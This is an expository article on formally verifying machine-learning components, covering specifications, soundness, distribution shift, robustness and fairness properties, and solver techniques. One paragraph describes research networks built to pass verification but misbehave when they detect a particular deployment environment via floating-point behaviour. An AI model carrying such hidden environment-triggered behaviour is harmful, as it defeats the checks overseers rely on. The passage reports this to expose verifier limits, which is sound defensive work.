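# Formal verification of machine learning systems and the meaning of correctness for probabilistic components

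## What it means to verify a system that contains a learned component

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a model of a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must never do. Testing checks a program's results on some inputs, while a proof covers all of them. Chip designers use such proofs routinely, and the method has spread to software. In *Trustworthy AI* (2021), the computer scientist Jeannette Wing recalls how Microsoft's SLAM project found bugs in device drivers at a time when faulty drivers caused a significant share of Windows crashes.

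Over the past decade, researchers have tried to apply formal verification to learned components, the parts of a system that engineers fit to data instead of writing by hand. An automatic emergency brake shows why this is difficult. A neural network, which is a function with many adjustable numbers set by training, classifies camera images of the road as "obstacle" or "clear". A hand-written controller then applies the brake if the classification is "obstacle". An engineer can specify the controller in a few lines of logic, but nobody has a definition of "obstacle" in terms of pixels, and networks that do this job make mistakes.

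The network could be called correct in several senses. It might satisfy a logical property for every input, or fail no more often than a stated limit. It might make the decisions with the lowest expected loss (the average penalty assigned to a rule's decisions), or keep the frequency of each kind of harm below a risk limit, the highest frequency people accept. The network may be correct in one sense but not another. All of these definitions build on, or depart from, a scheme that is older than modern machine learning.

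### A system, an environment and a specification

The scheme has three ingredients: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a specification φ. The verifier, meaning the program or procedure that checks whether the specification holds, has to settle whether

S ∥ E ⊨ φ

which reads "S, running together with E, satisfies φ". If the answer is no, the verifier usually supplies a counterexample, a particular run of the system that breaks φ. If the answer is yes, some verifiers also supply a certificate, an object such as a proof from which a separate checker can confirm the claim.

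For the brake, S would include the camera, the network, the controller and the mechanics of the car. E would describe the road, the weather and other road users, and φ might be "the moving car never comes within one metre of an obstacle". If E allows a crate to fall off a bridge two metres ahead of the bumper, no brake can satisfy φ. Every "yes" therefore holds only for the stated environment.

For a single network the question has a narrower form. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, treat the network as a function f and write the property as

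x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y

that is, every input in the set X leads to an output in the set Y. The environment has shrunk to X and the specification to Y. A verifier for this problem can return "holds", "violated" or "unknown".

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question in its class. Suppose a car's stopping distance, across all the conditions in E, lies between 25 and 38 metres, and φ sets a limit of 40. A verifier that approximates to save time might establish only that the distance lies between 20 and 45 metres, so it cannot prove φ even though φ is true. That verifier is sound but incomplete, and the effort spent running it is wasted. An unsound verifier is worse because it can give false assurance.

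Definitions of soundness and completeness vary between papers. Liu and colleagues apply soundness only to the answer "holds", so a solver that wrongly returns "violated" can still be sound, but it is not complete. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) treats a false counterexample as a breach of soundness. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every true property. They point out that a program that only searches for counterexamples, and returns "true" whenever it finds none, is complete by this definition, so a safety engineer can infer little from the word "complete" alone.

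A verifier's soundness also depends on its implementation, which may have bugs. Competitions between neural-network verifiers have commonly checked the entrants' answers against one another, which would not expose a mistake that they all share. *SoundnessBench* (2024) instead supplies networks with known counterexamples hidden in them, so any verifier that declares such a network safe is unsound.

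Even a flawless verifier cannot determine whether the specification is the right one. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) distinguishes verification, checking whether engineers built the system to its specification, from validation, checking whether they built the right system for its safety purpose. Suppose φ requires the brake to stop the car for pedestrians and vehicles but does not cover fallen trees. The car could then hit a fallen tree while the proof remained valid. No verifier could catch this omission, because people supply φ and the verifier only checks the system against it.

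### Where learned components strain the scheme

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) lists five challenges: modelling the environment, writing the specification, modelling a system that learns, finding adequate computational engines, and building systems that are correct by construction.

A device driver's environment has a well-defined interface, and a verifier can safely let that environment do anything the interface permits. For rush-hour traffic, by contrast, engineers may be unable even to list the variables that matter, and if the model lets the surrounding cars do whatever physics allows, one of them can always swerve into the car under study. Seshia and colleagues expect such a model to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice. A useful E has to separate likely behavior from the barely possible, which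 is one place where probability enters the verification problem.

The specification is harder still. A picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels, with three colours at 256 levels each, is one of 256^1,800,000 possible pictures, a number with more than four million digits. Nobody can write a formula that picks out the ones that contain a car. Engineers have labelled examples instead, and the National Academies committee accordingly describes the training examples as the specification of a learned component. Such a specification is always incomplete. For inputs between the examples, safety rests on an assumption of smoothness, namely that an input between two known ones should get a response between theirs.

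*The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which describes a verification tool, observes that research has concentrated on local robustness, the property that a network's classification does not change anywhere within a set distance of a given input. The paper explains that researchers focus on this narrower property because it stays well defined for images and text, where a full functional specification is often impractical or impossible.

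Seshia and colleagues propose specifying the whole vehicle rather than the network, by requiring the vehicle to keep a minimum distance from any object while it moves. This requirement is easy to formalise and does not mention machine learning, but proving it still requires an assumption about how often, and on which pictures, the network goes wrong. Nine years later, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) reports that safety requirements still rarely arrive as complete formal specifications. It suggests that foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) could draft candidate requirements, which formal consistency checks, evidence and human reviewers would then test. The paper still lists as a research problem how a specification should express uncertainty, when the usual form is either true or false.

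The other three challenges concern S and the proof process. A conventional verifier examines a fixed program, but a component that keeps learning after release soon differs from the version that was verified. Size is another obstacle. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues) notes that the benchmarks of the main verification competition use networks with a few hundred to a few million parameters, while large language models have hundreds of billions. Finally, nobody has a general method for correctness by construction, which would mean training a component so that it satisfies φ from the outset.

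Wing restates the scheme to make room for all this. She writes the traditional question as E, M ⊨ P, with M for the system and P for the property, and proposes a new one:

D, M ⊨ P

Here M is the learned model and D is the data, including both what engineers have for training and testing and the unseen data the model will receive in use. D can be a probability distribution or a random process that generates inputs, which makes the description of the environment probabilistic. The property P is often probabilistic too. For example, fairness becomes a statement about averages, and differential privacy (a guarantee that no one person's data affects the output much) becomes a limit on how much two probabilities can differ.

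A traditional property begins "for all inputs x". For a learned model, Wing argues that it is reasonable to quantify over distributions, though not over all of them, since a detector of road obstacles need not work on X-rays. The specification must therefore include the right class of distributions, and she leaves open how to state it. She also sees a circularity, because engineers may well make the same assumptions about unseen data that they used to build the model. If those assumptions are wrong, both the model and the proof fail. She notes that traditional verification also takes its environment specification E on trust, but a device driver's interface is documented in a manual, while the distribution of road scenes is not documented anywhere. She suggests checking the assumed data distribution D with separate statistical tools, or starting from a specification simple enough to inspect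 by hand and refining it.

The problem that can arise with D is called distribution shift, a difference between the inputs that engineers used for training or testing and those that the component meets in use. Let x be the picture and y its correct label. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder* (2021) separates three cases. In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same, as when the first snow changes how the pictures look but not what counts as an obstacle. In target shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same, as when obstacles become more common but look the same as before. In concept shift, the relation between x and y changes, for example because the manufacturer decides that plastic bags no longer count as obstacles. Under target shift, the detector misses the same share of obstacles as it did in the test,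 and only the total number of misses changes, but under covariate shift the share measured in the test may be useless for predicting misses in use.

The National Academies committee distinguishes several ways that training data can differ from the operating conditions, the range of situations for which engineers claim the guarantee. The data may cover only some of those conditions, or may come from a simulator. The mix of cases may also change, which lowers accuracy because training tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. For example, the mix changes when a hospital for veterans adopts a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital.

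### Four meanings of "probabilistic"

Ordinary neural networks are deterministic. In the definition that Liu and colleagues give, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of real numbers, adds a constant vector and applies a simple fixed function. Under this definition, the same picture always yields the same answer. Wing calls learned models inherently probabilistic and says that the edges of a deep network are labelled with probabilities, which is not right for ordinary networks. The word "probabilistic" can refer to four different things in this field, and we can infer little about the others from a guarantee about one.

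The randomness is often in the inputs. Fog, glare and pedestrians appear with certain frequencies, so even a fully deterministic detector fails with a certain frequency. The violation probability is the probability that the component breaks its specification under a stated distribution of inputs, so it depends on both the detector and the distribution.

Outputs can be random as well. A language model usually draws each word at random from a list of weighted candidates, so one question can get many answers. Networks without deliberate sampling can vary too, as Szász and colleagues explain, because computers round the result of each addition and parallel hardware may change the order of the additions. For example, in double-precision arithmetic that rounds downwards, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 comes to 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 comes to 1. Szász and colleagues define such a network as correct if every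 output with a non-zero chance of occurring satisfies the property, so their definition doesn't depend on how likely each possible output is.

A third meaning applies when the output is a probability, as when a detector returns 0.03 as the probability of an obstacle in a picture instead of "clear". The function that computes this number may be deterministic. One can check its calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the pictures that received 0.03, about 3% should show an obstacle.

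Finally, there is ignorance about the detector's true miss rate. Under fixed conditions this rate is a definite number, but nobody knows it, and a test gives limited evidence about it. If the rate is 1%, the detector still has about a 37% chance of missing none of 100 independently chosen obstacles. Statisticians express the strength of such evidence as a confidence level, which is how often a procedure yields a true bound over repeated samples. So in the claim "with 95% confidence, the detector misses fewer than 1 obstacle in 1,000", the 1 in 1,000 describes the detector's performance on random inputs, while the 95% describes the test. The National Academies committee distinguishes uncertainty due to a model's own inaccuracy from uncertainty due to operating in an environment the system does not recognise. More testing under the old conditions does not reduce the second kind.

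### Training procedure, trained model, whole system

"We have verified the AI" can refer to at least three objects, one of which is the training procedure. A claim about the procedure might be that, for nearly all training sets we could have drawn, it yields a model that errs on fewer than 2% of new inputs. This can be true even if the one model a company ships is an exception. Engineers can also use the procedure to obtain a property P by making P a constraint during training, as Wing suggests. According to Dolcetti and colleagues, most research deals with models after training. They cite evidence that certified training, which aims at provable robustness, raises worst-case accuracy but drastically lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

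Most neural-network verifiers examine the trained model as a mathematical function, which can behave differently from the program that runs in the car. Szász and colleagues constructed networks that behave well as mathematical functions but misbehave in a particular deployment environment, which they detect from the order or precision of floating-point operations. Every verifier the team tested was vulnerable. This proves that a guarantee about the mathematical function does not automatically hold for the deployed program. It is not evidence that honestly trained networks behave this way, because constructing such a network requires an attacker who knows the deployment hardware.

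Verification also has to consider the whole system, because a network's errors cause harm only through the system that acts on them. Dolcetti and colleagues fairly object that few verification methods look beyond the model to the data processing around it and the components it interacts with. They also maintain that a system is safe only if all its components and interactions are safe, which is too strict if "safe" means "meets the system's target failure rate". The National Academies committee, writing on the state of knowledge at the end of 2024, compared the 97.0% accuracy of the best image classifier on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, with a common requirement in safety-critical systems of one error in a billion. The comparison is rough, since a misread photograph does not necessarily cause an accident, but the two error rates differ by a factor of thirty million. The committee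 concluded that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close such a gap, and that engineers must design systems that meet the target even though the learned component does not, for instance by adding radar and lidar to the camera.

### Four detectors

An invented example makes the choice between definitions concrete. A car with an automatic brake repeatedly approaches a crossing, and an obstacle is present in 1% of approaches. Four detectors are on offer. Detector N never brakes. Detector A always brakes. Detector P misses 1% of obstacles and brakes needlessly in 5% of clear approaches. Detector Q misses only 0.1% of obstacles, but brakes needlessly in 20% of clear approaches. Over 100,000 approaches, of which 1,000 have an obstacle and 99,000 do not, the average results are these:

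| Detector | Obstacles missed | Needless stops | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 1,000 | 0 | 99.0% |
| A | 0 | 99,000 | 1.0% |
| P | 10 | 4,950 | 95.0% |
| Q | 1 | 19,800 | 80.2% |

The figures depend on the distribution of inputs. If obstacles become five times as common and look the same as before, P misses 50 of them and Q misses 5, even though neither detector has changed.

Which of the four is correct depends on the specification. Only A is correct under "brake whenever there is an obstacle", and none is if the specification adds "and never on a clear road". N makes the right decision more often than any of the others, even though it never brakes. Replacing P with Q prevents nine misses per 100,000 approaches but causes 14,850 more needless stops, and the table does not determine whether that is an improvement.

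## Correctness as a logical property of every input

The strictest definition of correctness ignores frequencies. An engineer picks a set X of inputs and a condition ψ, and counts the network f as correct if

∀x ∈ X: ψ(x, f(x))

which reads "for every input x in X, x and its output together satisfy ψ". One exception makes the network incorrect, even if that input never comes up in use. In return, a proof does not depend on how often each input occurs. The first snow of the winter cannot undermine it, provided that the snowy pictures still lie in X.

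### Four kinds of property

Local robustness at a given input x₀ has the form

∀x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε ⇒ class(f(x)) = class(f(x₀))

The double bars stand for a distance, often the largest change to any single input value. For a picture, ε then limits how much the brightness of each pixel may change. The formula does not include the true class of x₀, so a network that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow is still locally robust at that picture if it makes the same mistake after every change within ε.

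A second kind of property is a rule that ties a region of inputs to acceptable outputs. The best-known examples come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had been using a table of more than 2 gigabytes to turn sensor measurements into advice, and explored replacing it with 45 small networks that need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It returns a score for each of five advisories, namely clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the lowest score wins. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a verifier of that name, lists ten properties of these networks. Property φ₃ concerns an intruder straight ahead and closing. Suppose that

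- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet,
- the intruder's direction is within 0.06 radians of straight ahead,
- its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians (π would be exactly head-on), and
- the speeds are at least 980 feet per second for the drone and 960 for the intruder.

In the encounters it covers, property φ₃ requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score. The verifier proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied. The aircraft in these encounters are moving fast enough to meet in less than a second, so φ₃ covers only a small range of encounters. Within that range, it rules out one advisory but doesn't choose among the other four.

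Two other properties, φ₂ and φ₈, failed for different reasons. φ₂ requires that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The verifier found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks, but the fault was in the specification. The team later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The counterexample to φ₈ was an input for which a network's output differed from the original table, and the developers planned to retrain that network. In both cases the verifier could only report a violation, and people had to decide whether to change the network or the rule.

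Monotonicity requires an output to move in one direction when an input does. If a network computes braking force from closing speed and distance, raising the closing speed alone should never lower the force:

x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ, and x′ⱼ = xⱼ for all j ≠ i ⇒ f(x′) ≥ f(x)

The fourth kind is individual fairness. For a network that decides on loans, split each applicant's data into sensitive attributes s, such as gender, and the remaining attributes n. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, give the usual definition:

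‖n − n′‖ ≤ ε and s ≠ s′ ⇒ class(f(s, n)) = class(f(s′, n′))

One fairness property requires that any two applicants who differ in gender, and by at most a small tolerance ε in their other attributes, get the same decision. *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes (Bollig, 2026), sets ε to zero, so the other attributes must match exactly. Both versions differ from fairness defined by averages, because a network could approve equal shares of men and women and still refuse a particular woman whom it would have approved as a man.

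### Properties that compare two runs

A single input can show that a network violates φ₃, but showing that it violates fairness takes two. To tell whether a refused application was unfair, someone has to run the network again with the gender changed. *CertiFair* (2022) therefore concludes that a search for counterexamples has to cover pairs of inputs. Computer scientists call a property that relates several runs of a program a hyperproperty, and *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) expresses monotonicity, fairness and global robustness as hyperproperties.

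Global robustness extends local robustness from one chosen input to all of them:

∀x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

Properties that compare two runs need no labelled data, because we can show that a network treats two near-identical loan applicants differently without knowing which applicants deserve a loan. The standard way to prove such a property is to place two copies of the network side by side and treat them as one larger network, with the pair (x, x′) as its input and the pair (f(x), f(x′)) as its output. Fairness then becomes an ordinary property of the larger network, and existing verifiers can attempt to prove it. The proof is harder, however, because the larger network has twice as many units and the proof must cover more than a small region around one input. *Reluplex* reports proofs of global robustness only for small networks.

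Global robustness is also impossible for any detector that gives more than one answer, if ε is one colour level or more. If detector P classifies two pictures differently, we can turn one into the other by changing one colour value of one pixel by one level at a time. P's answer must change at some step, and no person could tell apart the pictures just before and after it. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) notes that only an entirely degenerate model can be locally robust at every point.

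Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, illustrate the problem with a classifier with a single numerical input. It classifies all five of its training examples correctly and switches class at about 0.695, but one of those examples is 0.7, so a change of less than 0.006 flips the answer. No useful classifier can be locally robust at every point, but a proof of local robustness at a particular image is still true and may be worth having. The paper's conclusion that efforts to certify robustness are necessarily futile therefore goes too far.

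Two repairs weaken the property near the boundary between classes. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* adds an extra output, "cannot certify", and relaxes the requirement wherever the network returns it. Athavale and colleagues require agreement only where the network is confident, meaning that the highest of its output probabilities exceeds a threshold κ:

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(f(x)) > κ ⇒ class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

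They can also repeat the check with different thresholds to find the lowest κ at which a given network passes. Both repairs admit useless networks as well as useful ones. A network that always returns "cannot certify" passes the first test, and a network whose confidence never exceeds κ passes the second no matter how inconsistent its predictions are.

### What a specification language must fix

A property on paper still has to reach the verifier in a form with one meaning. VNN-LIB is the common format for this purpose, and many verifiers use it to compete in VNN-COMP, the yearly competition. A query in VNN-LIB contains the property, while the network stays in a separate file, usually in the ONNX format, so that engineers can verify the file they actually deploy. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, identify four defects in the first version and repair them as follows:

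| Defect of version 1.0 | Consequence | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No formal syntax | Solvers read incompatible variants | A formal grammar |
| Only one network, with one input and one output | Users merge networks before verification, so they check a different file from the one they deploy | Several networks or copies of a network, several inputs and outputs, access to hidden layers |
| No number types | A solver may assume exact real numbers although the network runs on rounded ones | A declared type for every input and output |
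| No formal semantics | Nobody can prove a solver correct | A mathematical definition of what each query means |

The second repair matters most for comparing two runs. A user can declare a network, declare another as "equal to" it, and write conditions that relate the two. Because both are declared to be the same network, the solver can reuse what it has deduced about one copy for the other. Another declaration covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

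The formal meaning of a query is a truth value. Given the network files, the query is true if some assignment z of values to the inputs makes every assertion hold:

∃z: a₁(z) ∧ a₂(z) ∧ … ∧ aₖ(z)

Users therefore submit the negation of the property they want to prove. To check the loan network for fairness, they assert that two applicants match in every attribute except gender and that the network's decisions for them differ. If the query is satisfiable, the solver returns a pair of applicants whom the network treats unfairly. If it is unsatisfiable, no such pair exists. These conclusions hold only if the assertions express the intended property. A user who accidentally requires an applicant to be both over 18 and under 17 will get "unsatisfiable" for every network, fair or not.

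ONNX has no formal semantics, and it keeps changing. Roy and colleagues therefore define the language relative to what they call a network theory, a list of what any model format must supply: its number types, its arithmetic and the function that each model file computes. Their definition is complete once someone fills in that list for a given version of ONNX. Until then, some of the old ambiguity remains, though it is now clear where. They also checked the standard's internal consistency in Agda, a program for writing machine-checked proofs.

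The standard still lets a solver ignore rounding and treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, but only if the user declares the inputs and outputs as "real" and so accepts that the result may be wrong.

By design, the language's assertions contain no quantifiers of their own, so it cannot express "for every output there is an input that produces it". Bollig's more general logic can express this, but neither language can express "with probability at least 99.9%".

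### The objection from perception

A formal language does not help if nobody knows what to write in it. Bollig raises the difficulty with a classifier of animal pictures, and the argument has four premises:

1. To prove a network fully correct, someone must first define the correct output for every input.
2. For a dog detector, this means a formula that picks out, from all possible pictures, those that show a dog.
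3. Nobody can write that formula.
4. If somebody could, we could evaluate the formula on each picture and would probably not need the network.

It follows that the properties we can prove of a dog detector are only partial.

The first two premises mostly define full correctness. The third describes the present state of knowledge, and decades of work on computer vision have given no reason to doubt it. The fourth is false as a general claim about networks. ACAS Xu already had a complete reference in its table, and its developers wanted networks to save memory. Sorting is another exception, since "the output contains the same numbers in ascending order" is a full specification but doesn't give a method for sorting. The fourth premise is plausible for perception, because a formula that separates pictures of dogs from other pictures would itself be a classifier, unless it took too long to evaluate.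 The conclusion needs only the first three premises. The fourth explains why the formula is missing, because engineers mostly turn to learning where they cannot write the rule.

A detector can satisfy many partial properties and still fail at its task. Detector N never brakes, so it misses every obstacle, and detector A always brakes. Because their outputs never change, both are locally robust at every picture and for every ε. They also satisfy global robustness and its weakened versions, and they are trivially fair and monotone.

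Adding the true label does not by itself exclude N. If engineers count the test pictures for which the network provably gives the right class throughout the surrounding region, N scores 99% on a test set with obstacles in 1% of pictures. To exclude both detectors, the specification needs at least one region where the network must brake and one where it must not, and engineers have to report the results for each class separately.

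Despite this objection, proving a partial property can still rule out a definite failure, as ACAS Xu shows. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a fault between the tested points, whereas the proof of φ₃ covers every point in its region. Such properties are easiest to state when the inputs are physical quantities, because engineers can then describe a dangerous region in numbers. For example, "distance under 1,800 feet" is a condition on one input of the ACAS Xu networks. This is harder for camera images, because no pixel gives the distance to a pedestrian.

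Engineers can also combine many properties, for instance by requiring the right class in a small region around each of a million labelled pictures. N and A would fail such a specification, but it would still be far from complete. If each of the 1,800,000 colour values in a picture may move by one level up or down, a region contains at most 3^1,800,000 of the 256^1,800,000 possible pictures. A million regions together cover a fraction that begins with more than three million zeros after the decimal point. Most possible pictures are meaningless noise, so the fraction that matters is the share of real road scenes the regions cover, which nobody knows how to calculate.

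The remaining reply, from Seshia and colleagues, is to specify the vehicle instead of the network. They consider a formal specification of the learned component unnecessary and, for some tasks, perhaps impossible. To test the component, they would settle for a "likely specification", which software infers from examples of the component's behaviour. Such a specification may reproduce the detector's mistakes, and the proof about the vehicle still depends on what those mistakes are. This is the only reply that gives a complete requirement, and it does so by leaving the perception problem to be handled some other way.

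### When robustness is the error

Local robustness assumes that the true class stays the same throughout the region, but the formula leaves this assumption out. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by looking for small changes that make human labellers see a different digit. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5, but excessively robust models still classified it as a 3.

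The next model examined provably gives the original picture's correct digit for 87% of the test pictures under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Within that limit, humans saw a different digit in 37% of the pictures altered by an automated method and in 88% of those altered by hand. The model agreed with the humans on 60% of the automated pictures and 12% of the handmade ones, which is about what one would expect from a model that always keeps its original answer. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed wrong answers on pictures that had become different digits.

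A limit of 0.4 is large, and Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was then the only image task on which models could be made strongly robust. With a limit of 0.3, the handmade changes succeeded in only 26% of cases. A smaller ε reduces this problem, but the model may then wrongly change its answer after a larger change that leaves the digit the same. Often no single ε avoids both errors, because the numerical distance between two images does not measure how much their meaning differs. In one of their examples, a change replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch plainly visible.

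A better measure of distance would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as the original task. If a distance always placed pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes, one labelled example of each class would be enough to classify every picture, because each new picture would belong to the class of its nearest example. Anyone who could define the right region for a robustness property could therefore already build a perfect classifier, so the objection from perception also applies to robustness, the property researchers adopted to avoid it.

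The same can happen to the automatic brake. Suppose that at night a pedestrian in dark clothes differs from the road behind by less than ε in every pixel. The picture of the empty road then lies within the region around the picture of the pedestrian. A detector that is locally robust there must give both pictures the same class, so proving it robust also proves that it misclassifies one of them.

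## How a neural network is proved to satisfy a property

A proof about a network has to cover every input in the set X, and there are usually far too many to try individually. Such proofs are possible because networks consist of simple pieces. After the matrix multiplication and addition in each layer, most networks that verifiers handle apply the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0) to each resulting number, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each application of ReLU is called a unit, and it is active if z is positive and inactive otherwise. If we know which units are active, the network reduces to one linear formula, and finding the largest value of a linear formula under linear constraints is routine. The difficulty is that K units allow up to 2^K combinations of active and inactive units.

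Bollig gives a network that is small enough to verify by hand:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The last two terms always add up to x₂. The first term is x₁ − x₂ when x₁ is larger and 0 otherwise, so the network computes max(x₁, x₂). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the output y cannot exceed 1, but a verifier has to prove this from the weights alone.

Trained networks are rarely this easy to read. Bollig's second network has the same shape but weights such as 0.33 and −1.03. It approximates the maximum, returning 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, but this is hard to tell from its weights. For this network y ≤ 1 is false, because the inputs 1 and 0 give about 1.148.

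### The network as a list of constraints

One way to prove y ≤ 1 is to write the network as a list of constraints, add the claim y > 1, and show that no numbers satisfy the whole list:

- 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1
- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), h₃ = ReLU(−x₂)
- y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃
- y > 1

Only the second line is nonlinear, and each ReLU in it has two linear cases. Either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z < 0 and h = 0. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold at once. For the max network, x₂ is never negative, so h₂ = x₂ and h₃ = 0. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and y = x₁. If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ = 0 and y = x₂. Both cases contradict y > 1, so there is no counterexample.

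Checking every combination of cases would take too long on a larger network, so the Reluplex verifier puts off splitting units into cases. It first ignores the link between each unit's input and output and finds numbers that satisfy the remaining linear constraints. It then corrects the numbers for any unit whose input and output do not match, and splits a unit into its two cases only when repeated corrections fail.

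Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choice with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. Suppose a unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Its output h then has to satisfy

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0. A standard optimisation program can then search for the largest possible y, which is 1 for the max network. The result also shows the margin by which the property holds, while an SMT solver returns only a yes or a no. The encoding needs the bounds l and u on z in advance, and it works better the closer they are to the true range of z.

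### Why the worst case is hard

The paper that introduced Reluplex proved that deciding whether a counterexample to a property exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one is at least as hard as any other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "p or not-q or r". Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true, and one unit tests each clause. For the clause above, ReLU(q − p − r) is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. To exclude values such as 0.5, two more units per variable compute ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1), which is zero only if p is exactly 0 or 1. An input that makes all these tests zero is a solution to the puzzle. A verifier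 that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and no known method does that despite decades of research.

This result concerns the worst case. Every known complete verifier can take exponential time on some networks, and an incomplete one avoids this by sometimes returning "unknown". A single input is enough to disprove a property, but most computer scientists believe that for some networks any proof that the property holds must be enormously long.

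In trained networks, however, many units never change state within X. In the max network, two of the three units keep the same state for all inputs between 0 and 1, which leaves two cases instead of eight. A smaller X usually leaves fewer units that can change state, which is one reason verifiers do best on local robustness with a small ε.

### Bounds that pass from layer to layer

Interval bound propagation calculates a range for every number in the network, one layer at a time. Suppose the inputs to a layer Wx + b lie between the vectors l and u. Let W⁺ contain the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. The results then lie between

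W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b

In the max network, x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. h₂ also lies between 0 and 1, and h₃ is 0, so the upper bound on y is 2. To reach it, x₂ would have to be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second, but the method does not track that both terms contain the same x₂.

Such losses grow with depth. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) had to use intervals for part of the calculation on networks that classify handwritten digits. Compared with a method that tracks shared inputs, this worsened a lower bound by 5.64 on a four-layer network and by 792 on a six-layer one.

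That better method, CROWN, bounds the output by linear formulas in the original inputs. It encloses each undecided unit between two straight lines:

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The slope λ of the lower line may be any number from 0 to 1. For the first unit of the max network, l = −1 and u = 1, so h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Adding x₂ gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5

Part of x₂ now cancels, so the bound falls from 2 to 1.5, but it still does not prove y ≤ 1.

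The choice of slope can decide whether a proof succeeds. Suppose we want to prove that y is never below x₁. The lower line gives y − x₁ ≥ (1 − λ)(x₂ − x₁), and the right side can be as low as −(1 − λ). A slope of λ = 0 therefore guarantees only that y is at least x₁ − 1, while λ = 1 proves the property. A version called α-CROWN iteratively adjusts the slopes of all undecided units to improve the final bound. Adjusting them cannot help with y ≤ 1, because that bound depends only on the upper line.

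All these methods are incomplete but sound, at least in exact arithmetic, because each approximation can only widen the range.

### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too wide, a verifier can split the problem and bound each part separately. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Put the original problem in a queue.
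2. Take a problem from the queue and calculate a lower bound on the margin by which the property holds.
3. If this bound is positive, the property holds for that part, and nothing more is necessary there.
4. Otherwise choose an undecided unit, create one subproblem in which it is active and another in which it is inactive, and add both to the queue.
5. If the queue is empty, the property holds everywhere.

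For the max network the margin is 1 − y, and since the property allows y = 1, a margin of zero is enough. CROWN's first lower bound on the margin is −0.5, so the verifier splits on the sign of x₁ − x₂. In the half where x₁ ≥ x₂, the first unit is active, so y = x₁ − x₂ + x₂ = x₁, which is at most 1. In the other half y = x₂, which is also at most 1, so the property is proved after one split.

Linear formulas are essential here. With intervals alone, the half where x₁ ≥ x₂ still gives h₁ ≤ 1 and h₂ ≤ 1, so the bound remains 2. Intervals give tighter bounds if we divide the inputs instead of the units. On a grid of squares with sides of length δ, the interval bound on y is 1 + δ, which never reaches 1. Even the weaker claim y ≤ 1.01 takes 10,000 squares, and the same resolution with five inputs would take ten billion boxes. If the verifier makes finer divisions only where necessary, dividing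 the inputs is practical for small control networks such as those of ACAS Xu, but not for networks that take images as input.

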